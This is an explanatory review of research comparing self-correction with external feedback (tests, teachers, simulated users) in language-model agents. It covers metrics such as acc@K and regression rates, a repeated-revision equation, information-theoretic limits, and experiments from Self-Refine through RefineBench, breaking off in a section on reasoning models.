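# External feedback compared with self-correction in steering language-model agents

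## What is being compared and how improvement is measured

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over several steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and can revise what it has done. Its first attempt often fails. The agent can then review the work alone, or an outside source, such as a test, another model or a person, can give it information about the attempt. Studies of which approach works better have often compared quite different things, even when their titles are similar.

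### One failed program, five ways to go on

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that takes a meeting room's bookings for a day and returns the number of hours the room is in use. The agent writes a function that adds up the lengths of the bookings. A hidden test, which the agent cannot see, uses bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12. The right answer is 3 hours, but the function returns 4 because it counts the shared hour twice.

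Under *independent retry*, the agent starts over without seeing the failed program. The next program may still happen to merge overlapping bookings, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

In *unguided revision*, the agent receives its failed program and a request to try again. It gets no information beyond its own earlier text. The agent may spot the double counting, or it may miss it and rewrite the lines that read the times, which were already correct.

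With *self-feedback*, the same model writes a critique of the program, then revises it. In the critique, the model might mention overlaps or suggest better variable names, but it can draw only on the task description, the failed program and what it learned in training. *Self-correction* covers both unguided revision and self-feedback, meaning any revision in which the agent gets no information from outside itself.

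A test result, even a bare "failed", gives the agent information it did not have. A fuller report, with the two bookings, the expected result of 3 and the returned 4, almost identifies the error. In the programming experiments in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026), such a report could include the number of tests passed, any timeout and the details of the first failure.

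Finally, a person might write, "Two teams sometimes share the room, so count that hour once." This comment covers every overlap, whereas the test covered only one. A person can also know things that appear in no test, such as that cancelled bookings stay in the list. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists domain expertise, constraints and login details among the things that people supply because an agent cannot reliably infer them. It divides human feedback into evaluations, direct corrections, guidance, and implicit signals that the agent infers from a person's behaviour. The amount of information in such feedback varies a good deal, and a thumbs-down on the bookings function gives the agent no more than a test that reports only "failed".

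*External feedback* is information about an attempt that comes from a test, a tool, another model or a person. A *verifier* is a procedure that decides whether an attempt is correct, such as a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on fixed inputs and check the results). Other tools, such as search engines, return observations that don't indicate whether the attempt is correct. When another model or a person comments on an attempt, the commenter is usually called the *teacher* and the model attempting the task the *student*. A *turn* is one attempt by the student and any response it receives.

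A teacher may or may not know more than the student. If it sees only the task and the failed attempt, it contributes a second reading and what it learned in its own training. If it also has the answer, the scoring rubric or the user's real wishes, it has *privileged information*. Experimenters often replace the person giving feedback with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the part. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user gave feedback to agents that write research reports. It looked up a rubric item that the draft had missed and asked for it in ordinary language.

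Comparing these loops separates three effects that a single before-and-after figure combines. The effect of more attempts is the difference between the first attempt and several independent retries. The effect of a feedback message is the difference between a loop that includes it and a loop with the same number of attempts that does not. To measure the effect of information that the student lacked, we compare a condition in which the teacher has the answer with one in which it does not, keeping everything else the same.

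### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two papers from March 2023 did much to popularise revision loops. In one of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. This is self-feedback as defined above. The average improvement across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but it varied widely. Evaluators' preference for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on school mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in mathematics grew to more than 5 points if an external source could flag the wrong answers, which suggests that finding the errors was the hard part.

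Madaan and colleagues also removed the critique, so that the model revised its drafts without guidance. The score fell from 27.5 to 24.8 on a task of making code run faster, and from 43.2 to zero on a task of rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment. The critique therefore clearly helped in their set-up. It is harder to say how much of the total gain came from the critique, because *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that some of the prompts for the first drafts were poor, with instructions or examples that did not fit the task.

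In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an actor attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model turns the score and the record of the attempt into a written lesson, which the actor reads before trying again. The scores drew on external signals, although many readers took the results as evidence that agents can correct themselves. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one. In a simulated household, the environment signalled when a task was complete, and one version of the evaluator used a hand-written rule to detect agents repeating the same actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own and the system ran them. This feedback was only partly external, because running the program showed what it actually did, but the model supplied the expected results, which could be wrong.

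An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems shows how much those runs mattered. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. With written reflection but no tests it solved 52%, with tests but no reflection 60%, and with both 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the ranking is suggestive rather than firm. Shinn and colleagues still offer a sensible explanation for the drop to 52%, which is that without tests the agent had no way to detect that a program was already right, so it kept editing. Bad tests also hurt performance. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion ended slightly below a single attempt (77.1% against 80.1%).

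Papers use these terms inconsistently. Kamoi and colleagues point out that researchers use "self-correction" both for a model working alone and for a model with access to search engines and code interpreters. They sort Reflexion's experiments by the outside information in each, whereas *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) places all of Reflexion under internal feedback. Cupiał and colleagues use "self-refinement" to mean revision without any critique, although the method named Self-Refine is built around critique. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced "intrinsic self-correction" for the strict sense, in which the model works alone. The information an agent received between attempts is a safer guide to what a paper studied than the label it uses.

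### Accuracy within K attempts

For tasks with a verifier, the basic measure is *acc@K*, the share of tasks that the agent solves within K attempts. In the protocol of Cupiał and colleagues the student attempts a problem, the verifier checks the answer, and the episode ends at the first success. Otherwise the teacher comments and the student tries again, up to ten attempts in all. Two further measures describe the improvement:

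raw gain = acc@K − acc@1

normalized gain = (acc@K − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1)

Normalized gain is the share of initially unsolved tasks that the agent later solves. If one agent improves from 40% to 70% and another from 80% to 90%, their raw gains are 30 and 10 points, but each has solved half of the tasks it first missed. The adjustment is useful, but the two agents are still not fully comparable, because the tasks left at 80% are probably harder than those left at 40%.

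All of these measures can rise without any feedback. Suppose that each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.3, and that a verifier stops the agent at the first success but never sends it a message. Five attempts all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so the agent succeeds within five attempts about 83% of the time. That is a raw gain of 53 percentage points over a single attempt, and a normalized gain of 76%.

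Calculating this baseline from a study's first-attempt score assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent instead has a 0.6 chance of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half, its first-attempt accuracy is still 30%, but five retries reach only about 49%. Experimenters therefore have to run the retries to measure the baseline.

The 83% also depends on the verifier. An agent that writes five programs and submits one at random is still right 30% of the time. The other 53 points come from a signal that marks each attempt right or wrong, which is itself outside information. This signal is easy to overlook because it can be as little as one bit per attempt. Yet on a multiple-choice question with four options, one bit per attempt is enough for an agent that guesses blindly to find the right answer by its fourth guess, as long as it never repeats an option. Huang and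 colleagues examined earlier claims of successful self-correction and found that the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the loop. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but without it, revision lowered the score.

An agent that stops at its first success cannot replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so acc@K cannot fall as K grows. Someone who uses an agent without a verifier cares about the accuracy of the last answer after a fixed number of revisions, and that accuracy can fall.

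### Requirements met and requirements broken

Evaluators score a research report against a rubric, which is a list of separate requirements. A revision can meet requirements that the previous draft missed while failing others that the draft met. The *incorporation rate* is the share of previously unmet requirements that the revision meets, and the *regression rate* is the share of previously met requirements that it no longer meets.

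The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. If a draft meets a share m of its requirements, the revision changes that share by

(1 − m) × incorporation rate − m × regression rate

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash initially met 63.9% of their requirements. When the agent revised without any outside diagnosis, it fixed 26.2% of the unmet requirements but broke 16.0% of those already met. Because far more requirements were met than unmet at the start, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving the share met at 63.8%. When the agent received comments from a model that had seen the rubric results, it fixed 39.6% and broke 13.4%, and the share rose to 71.1%.

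Papers also measure improvement differently. Chen and colleagues count only the requirements that the feedback asked for, and by that measure all five of their agents incorporated more than 90% when the feedback named a single missing item. Sabharwal and colleagues get 35% to 40% with feedback, which is compatible with that result because they count everything the draft lacked, whether or not the feedback mentioned it.

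### Four checks on a reported gain

The first thing to check is whether both methods had the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to school mathematics problems. Two rounds of this debate used nine responses and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote reached 82.5% with three independent answers and 88.2% with nine. Debate therefore looks slightly better than a vote with three answers, but clearly worse than one with the same number of responses.

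Equal information is harder to ensure, because the first prompt can state the requirements less clearly than the later ones. In one Self-Refine task, the model must write a sentence that contains 20 to 30 given words. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they stated the requirements more clearly in the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Kamoi and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that search the web to correct an answer but not to write it. They accept using a code interpreter only for correction, which is reasonable because there is nothing to run until a program exists. Similarly, a teacher with privileged information, such as the correct answer, may well improve results more than plain retrying does, but that alone does not show that its explanations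 are good.

The decision to stop can depend on the agent's own judgment, a verifier that would also be available in real use, or an answer key that exists only in the experiment. Programmers often have tests to run, but if the hidden test that grades the bookings function also ends the loop, the score measures performance in a situation that the agent's user will never be in.

The last check is cost, which can differ even when methods are given the same number of attempts. Huang and colleagues count three model calls for one round of self-feedback and five for two rounds, compared with one for a single answer. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) compared elaborate programming agents with simple baselines, such as retrying, on 164 short problems. The elaborate designs did no better, and agents with similar accuracy could differ in cost by almost a factor of a hundred. *Identical Runs, Different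 Results* (2026), a study of repeated runs by coding agents, cites the demand that cost and accuracy be reported together. Human feedback mainly takes somebody's time. The user who spends two minutes on a comment about overlapping bookings could have let the agent run a batch of retries instead, provided there was a test for finding a successful one.

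## What theory says about revising with and without outside information

Whether revision helps depends on how often it fixes mistakes, how often it breaks correct work, and how much of the work was correct to begin with.

### The repeated-revision equation

The earlier formula for the requirements in a report works for whole answers too. If an agent has a share A of its answers right, an incorporation rate of c and a regression rate of g, its accuracy after a revision is

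A(1 − g) + (1 − A)c

Suppose a revision makes a fraction g of right answers wrong and corrects a fraction c of wrong answers. Accuracy A then becomes A(1 − g) + (1 − A)c. It stops changing when the losses, Ag, equal the gains, (1 − A)c, which happens at A = c/(c + g). On average, a revision raises accuracy below this value and lowers it above. If both rates stay the same, each round multiplies the distance to c/(c + g) by 1 − c − g, so the starting accuracy has no effect on where the agent ends up.

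In an invented example, an agent starts with accuracy A = 0.60 and revises alone, correcting wrong answers at rate c = 0.15 and making right answers wrong at rate g = 0.15. The first revision loses 9 percentage points and gains 6, so accuracy falls to 0.57. It falls to about 0.55 after the second revision and approaches 0.50 with further revisions. If outside feedback raises c to 0.40 and leaves g at 0.15, accuracy instead rises to 0.67, then to about 0.70, and approaches about 0.73.

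Even this better reviser lowers the accuracy of an agent that starts out accurate enough. With c = 0.40 and g = 0.15, one revision raises an agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.535 but lowers another's from 0.90 to 0.805, because the second agent has nine right answers to break for every wrong one to fix. At 90% accuracy, c must be at least nine times g to keep accuracy from falling.

Real models show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 models with public weights answer questions and then reconsider without new information. Two of Meta's Llama models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones on a set of yes/no reading questions, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% on school mathematics. Yet the larger model's accuracy fell by 1.1 points and the smaller model's rose by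 25.5. Based on Zhang's counts, the larger model started at 89% accuracy, slightly above its limit of about 87%, while the smaller model started at 17%, far below its limit of about 65%.

The equation also covers independent retries. An agent that starts over each time with a 0.3 chance of success, and has no verifier, has c = 0.3 and g = 0.7, because a fresh attempt discards right and wrong answers alike. Its limit is 0.3, so retrying doesn't improve its accuracy. A perfect verifier that stops the agent at its first success sets g to zero. Accuracy after t revisions is then 1 − (1 − c)^t (1 − A₀), where A₀ is the starting accuracy, and four revisions bring this agent to the 83% calculated earlier for five attempts. Outside information can therefore help in two ways, since a verifier mainly protects right answers and a diagnosis mainly helps to fix wrong ones.

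### Confidence, critique and other published models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the same equation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They built on their group's earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which split self-correction into two skills. Confidence is the probability that a model keeps a right answer (1 − g), and critique is the probability that it corrects a wrong one (c). Neither skill helps much without the other. For example, a model that never changes an answer has perfect confidence but doesn't become more accurate.

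Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured curves for the combinations of eight models and eight datasets that they tried. They also supplied Llama3-8B's first answers so that its starting accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Its accuracy converged to the same level each time, even when that meant falling from 100%. With the prompt "Are you sure?", its accuracy on school mathematics fell towards a lower limit. Yang and colleagues think these results nearly rule out self-correction and recommend external feedback instead, although the only outside help they tested was a perfect verifier.

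Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, derived the same limit and applied it to each question separately, with a margin for error. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, were more hopeful about the same mathematics, because on a problem that a model almost never solves, even a low limit is higher than the starting accuracy. They had a model with 8 billion parameters check and rewrite its solutions many times in parallel runs, then took a majority vote. This solved five of nine competition problems on which a vote over 128 single attempts had failed. One of the five took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. For one of the five, none of the 128 single attempts had been right, so a vote over more retries would probably not have helped.

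Such a vote can succeed even when most runs end on a wrong answer, because the wrong answers differ from one another and the right answer is still the most common. For the same reason, revision can lower the average accuracy of individual answers without lowering the accuracy of the vote, as *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out.

### Why the rates do not stay constant

Constant rates are an idealisation, partly because some errors are easier to fix than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of an agent's wrong answers have a 0.6 chance of repair in each round and the other half have no chance. Then c is 0.30 in the first round but only about 0.17 in the second, because the agent cannot fix most of the remaining errors.

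Shrinking gains do not prove that the rates are falling, however. In the earlier example with c = 0.40 and g = 0.15, accuracy rises by 7 points, then by about 3, then by about 1.4, even though both rates stay constant. Cupiał and colleagues found that most of the gain from feedback arrives in the first few turns, which is compatible with either constant or falling rates.

Yang and colleagues checked the assumption for Llama3-8B and found both rates nearly constant across rounds. But their model saw only its latest answer, whereas many agents keep a growing record of earlier attempts. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that as revisions accumulated, models changed more and more correct open-ended answers to wrong ones, but rarely changed their answers to multiple-choice questions.

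The rates may also depend on how strong the model is. According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), stronger models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to fix. Slips in calculation made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of those of the stronger DeepSeek model, and a second look often catches a slip but seldom a wrong approach. A strong model would then have more right answers to lose and fewer errors that it can repair. However, on the school mathematics test in Zhang's data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at 80% and fixed 48% of its errors, while Llama-3.1-8B started much lower and fixed 35%.

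The prompt also affects c and g. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same first answers to the yes/no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the more forceful demands to switch did more to make right answers wrong than to correct wrong ones. So c and g describe a model with a particular prompt on a particular task, and a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

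### Judging an answer and producing one

In theory, self-correction can work because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. For example, finding the factors of a very large number is hard, but checking them only takes multiplication. If a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, it can improve its answers without new information by writing several and rejecting those that look wrong.

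*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurement called the *generation-verification gap*. It is the accuracy of a model's answers after the model filters them by its own scores, minus their accuracy before filtering. In an invented example, a model is right 30% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. About 46% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 16 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, however many answers it wrote.

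In their experiments on mathematics, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every judging method, even though they could solve some of the problems. Most models also failed to improve themselves on information retrieval and on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the writer's. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's small models may well do better. Model size is less likely to explain the retrieval result, since a model that has never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

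In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested throughout training whether the models could state each fact and whether they could recognise it. The models could recognise facts before they could state them, but this gap usually closed with more training. Models with too little exposure to a fact could do neither. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The lottery numbers receive little lasting coverage, and the models did not fully master them for any year.

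On factual questions, a model can gain the most from checking itself when it partly knows the answer. Its checks can also rely on outdated knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

### Information the agent has never had

An agent cannot correct some errors by judging its own work, however long it spends. Suppose half the users of the agent that adds up meeting-room bookings want cancelled bookings counted, half do not, and nobody mentions this in the request. The agent receives the same text from both groups, so if it satisfies one group with probability q, it satisfies the other with probability 1 − q. Its average success rate is therefore one half, however long it reflects. One sentence from the user stating their preference can raise the maximum success rate to 100%.

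This example illustrates the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If an agent can learn about a user's wish only through some input, nothing it computes from that input can contain more information about the wish than the input does. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) explains that observation, intervention and independent verification can add information. A related result, Fano's inequality, gives a minimum error rate based on how much information is missing. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies it to models that answer a question in one pass.

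The repeated-revision equation gives the same result, with accuracy drifting towards chance when the agent has no relevant information. Such an agent changes its right answers as often as its wrong ones. On a yes/no question, the rate at which it corrects wrong answers (c) therefore equals the rate at which it abandons right ones (g), and accuracy drifts towards 50%. With four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer finds the right one a third of the time, so c is a third of g and accuracy drifts towards 25%.

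The argument applies only when information is absent. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, and a model may know a fact that it failed to use in its first attempt. In both cases the model already has information it could use to correct itself, and the inequality cannot show whether it will succeed. An agent can also sometimes obtain information it lacks. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) gives the example of an unfamiliar programming library. An agent can write trial programs and learn from the results, whereas methods that only reason for longer are limited to what the model already knows.

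New information does not automatically help, either. *Not All Gap Correction Helps* (2026) represents a model's error as a vector e and the effect of added information as a shift d. The error shrinks only if

−e · d > |d|² / 2

To reduce the error, the shift has to point against it and not be too large. Even a shift in exactly the right direction increases the error if it is more than twice as long as the error.

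### When language feedback guarantees learning

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, asked when an agent can learn from comments alone. The agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words, but never sees the action's score, which is between 0 and 1. Both the score and the feedback depend on a hidden *hypothesis*, such as a description of the films a user enjoys. The agent's *regret* is the total score it loses by not choosing the best action from the start.

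The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true hypothesis must be among those the agent considers. The agent must be able to work out how well any action would score under a given hypothesis, and to tell whether a comment is consistent with a hypothesis. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits the comments at least as well as any other.

Under these assumptions, their algorithm HELiX keeps every hypothesis that the feedback has not ruled out. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest score that any remaining hypothesis allows. Over T steps the regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on the average loss takes about 16 times as many steps. Because the guarantee only covers the long run, any particular revision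 can still make things worse.

The speed of learning depends on what the feedback contains. Xu and colleagues calculate this speed for a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. The last column below applies their formulas to an invented case with five steps and ten options per step, and gives only the order of magnitude.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
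|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

An agent told only that its answer is wrong has to search through whole combinations of steps, but one told where the first error is can correct the steps one at a time. This takes fewer attempts only if the agent remembers earlier feedback, just as the blind guesser on a four-option question must not repeat an option. The constant-rate equation does not account for this memory, even though each option ruled out raises the chance that the next guess is right.

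Real agents break the theory's assumptions in ordinary ways. The bookings agent may never consider that cancelled meetings stay in the list. It may think a comment about one overlap applies only to that overlap, or understand the comment and still write faulty code. A teacher that keeps blaming the wrong line is biased, and the theory allows only small errors of this kind. The theory also assumes a fixed hypothesis and an unchanging environment, so it does not cover a user who changes their mind or an agent that deletes a file.

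Xu and colleagues themselves doubt whether every model can choose the best action under a given hypothesis, or propose hypotheses that are both varied and faithful to the evidence. They also suspect that the usual method of putting the history in the prompt and acting on the model's best guess has no such guarantee, because it explores too little. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX generally collected more reward than this method.

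Later work tries to make agents less dependent on reading every comment correctly. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method called TRACE, which tests the information an agent extracts from a comment before relying on it. On a film-recommendation task, one version succeeded in 73% of cases within 20 evaluated outputs, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods. When the experimenters corrupted some of the extracted information, TRACE also performed better than a method that simply accumulated it, provided that the check for false information remained reliable.

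## Experiments on self-correction without outside help

Self-Refine, Reflexion and similar methods made many researchers optimistic that a language model could improve its answers by reviewing them. Two papers from later in 2023 gave reasons for doubt. One tested self-correction without access to the correct answers, and the other tested finding errors separately from fixing them.

### The 2023 experiments

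Huang and colleagues chose question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains, and kept most of the original prompts. They ran the model through up to two rounds of self-feedback, once using an answer key to end the loop as soon as the model's answer was right, and once without the key.

With the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4's rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 74.7% and GPT-4's to 89.0%. The largest drop was on the multiple-choice test of common sense, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another option.

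The harm depended on the model and the wording. The researchers also tried three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, with 200 questions from each test. When the prompt only asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question, while Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 41.5%. For GPT-4-Turbo, it is safer to conclude that review did not help than that it did harm.

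Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is right. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested this more directly in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that change places. For four of the five kinds, people without special training marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly, so the errors were easy to see.

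GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no error, in only 52.9% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in less than 15%. Longer checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about every step instead of just answering yes or no, its score rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on the object-tracking puzzles but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction puzzles. More elaborate checks also produced more false alarms on error-free solutions.

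To test whether PaLM 2 could correct an error when given its location, Tyen and colleagues cut the solution off just before the first error, had the model write a different next step, and let it finish from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. Cutting at a random place corrected 5% to 22%, because a new attempt sometimes succeeds anyway, so knowing the true location added 7 to 24 percentage points. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since more than half of the wrong answers to every kind of puzzle stayed wrong even with the right location.

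The repair also made a few correct answers wrong, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate from the rates on the object-tracking puzzles that repair would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%, as the repeated-revision equation implies.

These experiments tested GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama-2, which newer models have long since replaced, so the results may not hold for current models. The experiments also used short questions with a single right answer, while most people ask agents to revise other kinds of work.

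### Newer models and open-ended problems

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 problems from 11 domains. About half are in mathematics and statistics, and the rest include law essays from the California bar exam and humanities essays from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions. GPT-4.1 judged whether a response met each item, and a response passed only if it met all of them.

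Every model had up to five turns. In the unguided condition, called self-refinement, the model saw its previous response and decided whether to change it or stop. In the guided condition, it received the checklist items that its previous response had failed. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models passed.

| Model | First attempt | Fifth turn, alone | Fifth turn, guided |
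|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Across all 34 models, four turns of revising without outside help changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. This strict measure does not capture some of the damage. DeepSeek-R1's pass rate hardly changed, but the average share of checklist items that its responses met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. For GPT-4.1, the share fell from 67.9% to 64.2%.

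Some models did improve without outside help. On the 142 law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points (about 11 problems) and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 (about 7). Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 13 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that is only about 4 of 30 problems, and it gained 0.8 points on the new benchmark. Lee and colleagues warn that the results may depend on the domain, the prompts and settings such as the maximum response length, which they set at 10,000 tokens.

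An earlier version of *RefineBench* from 2025, with 1,002 problems, reported that self-refinement made responses worse with each turn, and that open-weight models with fewer than 70 billion parameters persistently failed to use feedback. The conference version does not support either of these stronger claims. Several reasoning models improved slightly on their own, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters went from 20.9% to 89.5% with guidance. GPT-4.1 scored 17.2% in the earlier version and between 21.8% and 23.4% in the later one.

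The guided scores are close to a best case because the feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring. Few users could give an agent a complete list of what its work must contain.

### Evidence that self-correction helps

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which compares correction methods on seven sets of questions about common sense, science, mathematics and programming. Averaged over nine models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%. Chain-of-Verification raised it to 37.4%. In this method, the model writes questions that check the facts in its answer, answers them separately and then revises. On school mathematics, both methods raised accuracy by between 5 and 6 percentage points.

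Other methods without outside help did much worse. RCI, a simple critique-and-improve method, lowered average accuracy on four of the seven sets, and Reflexion without tools lowered it by 18.8 points on school mathematics. Methods with outside help improved accuracy more consistently. RARR, which searches for evidence about an answer and revises accordingly, raised the average on all seven sets, and Reflexion with tools raised it on all six it attempted.

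Tie and colleagues also measured how often two of the methods corrected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiled its right ones on three difficult sets. Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, while RARR corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If those rates held elsewhere, Chain-of-Verification would raise a model's accuracy if it started below about 84%, and RARR would do so if it started below about 91%.

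The baselines make the largest gains hard to believe, though. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing should score 25%, yet the average first attempt scored 18.6% and the large model Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.9%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 20% of a set of short programming problems, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B solved 73%. Perhaps the scoring missed answers in an unexpected format. If so, some revisions may have fixed the format without changing the reasoning.

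The prompts also give reason to doubt the results. The Self-Refine prompt states that the code contains an error, whether or not it does. In the example Tie and colleagues print, the question asks for the degree of a polynomial, but the model reviews a program that counts cars in a parking lot and judges it correct. The Reflexion prompt states that the previous attempt failed, and in one printed run the environment replies "Answer is CORRECT". If that reply determined whether the model tried again, Reflexion had outside help from an answer key.

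The methods also used more computation than their baselines, which were a single answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a single answer used 791 tokens on average and scored 68.5%, while Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens and scored 75.0%. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the difference, because step-by-step answers used 1,804 tokens and scored only 69.5%. Voting over several answers might produce a similar gain. In the debate experiment by Huang and colleagues, a vote over three answers raised GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics by about 6 points without any review.

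*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also reports gains on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning tasks and word games. The gains were most consistent where responses are easy to verify, as the generation-verification gap would predict. Stronger models sometimes gained little, and some weaker ones could not revise well. This experiment, too, lacks a comparison with repeated sampling.

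These findings conflict with those of Lee and colleagues less than they seem to. The successful methods in the benchmark by Tie and colleagues gave the model a procedure for checking its work, whereas the models in RefineBench could only try again. The scoring also differs, and a single final answer is easier to get entirely right than ten separate requirements. Both papers found that outside information helped more reliably than self-correction.

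Findings on hard science and mathematics still conflict. Tie and colleagues report that Self-Refine raised GPQA scores by an average of 22 points, while Lee and colleagues, who broke down results by domain for leading reasoning models, found changes of between −1.2 and +2.5 points in science and mathematics. The smaller figures are more credible because the GPQA baseline reported by Tie and colleagues is implausible.

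Self-correction helps in some cases and harms in others, so an obvious idea is to use it selectively. Zhang compared three policies: keeping the first answer, accepting every revision, and revising only when signals from the first answer suggested that revision was worthwhile. The selective policy was useful in some settings, but in others one of the other two did better.

### Models that already revise while they reason

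Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they often question or abandon an idea. They might therefore be better at correcting themselves than the models of 2023, and might also have little left to gain from another request to revise.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined how the answers of eight reasoning models changed within a single chain of thought. After a model reached its first candidate answer, over 90% of its later reflections confirmed that answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection might have been more useful.

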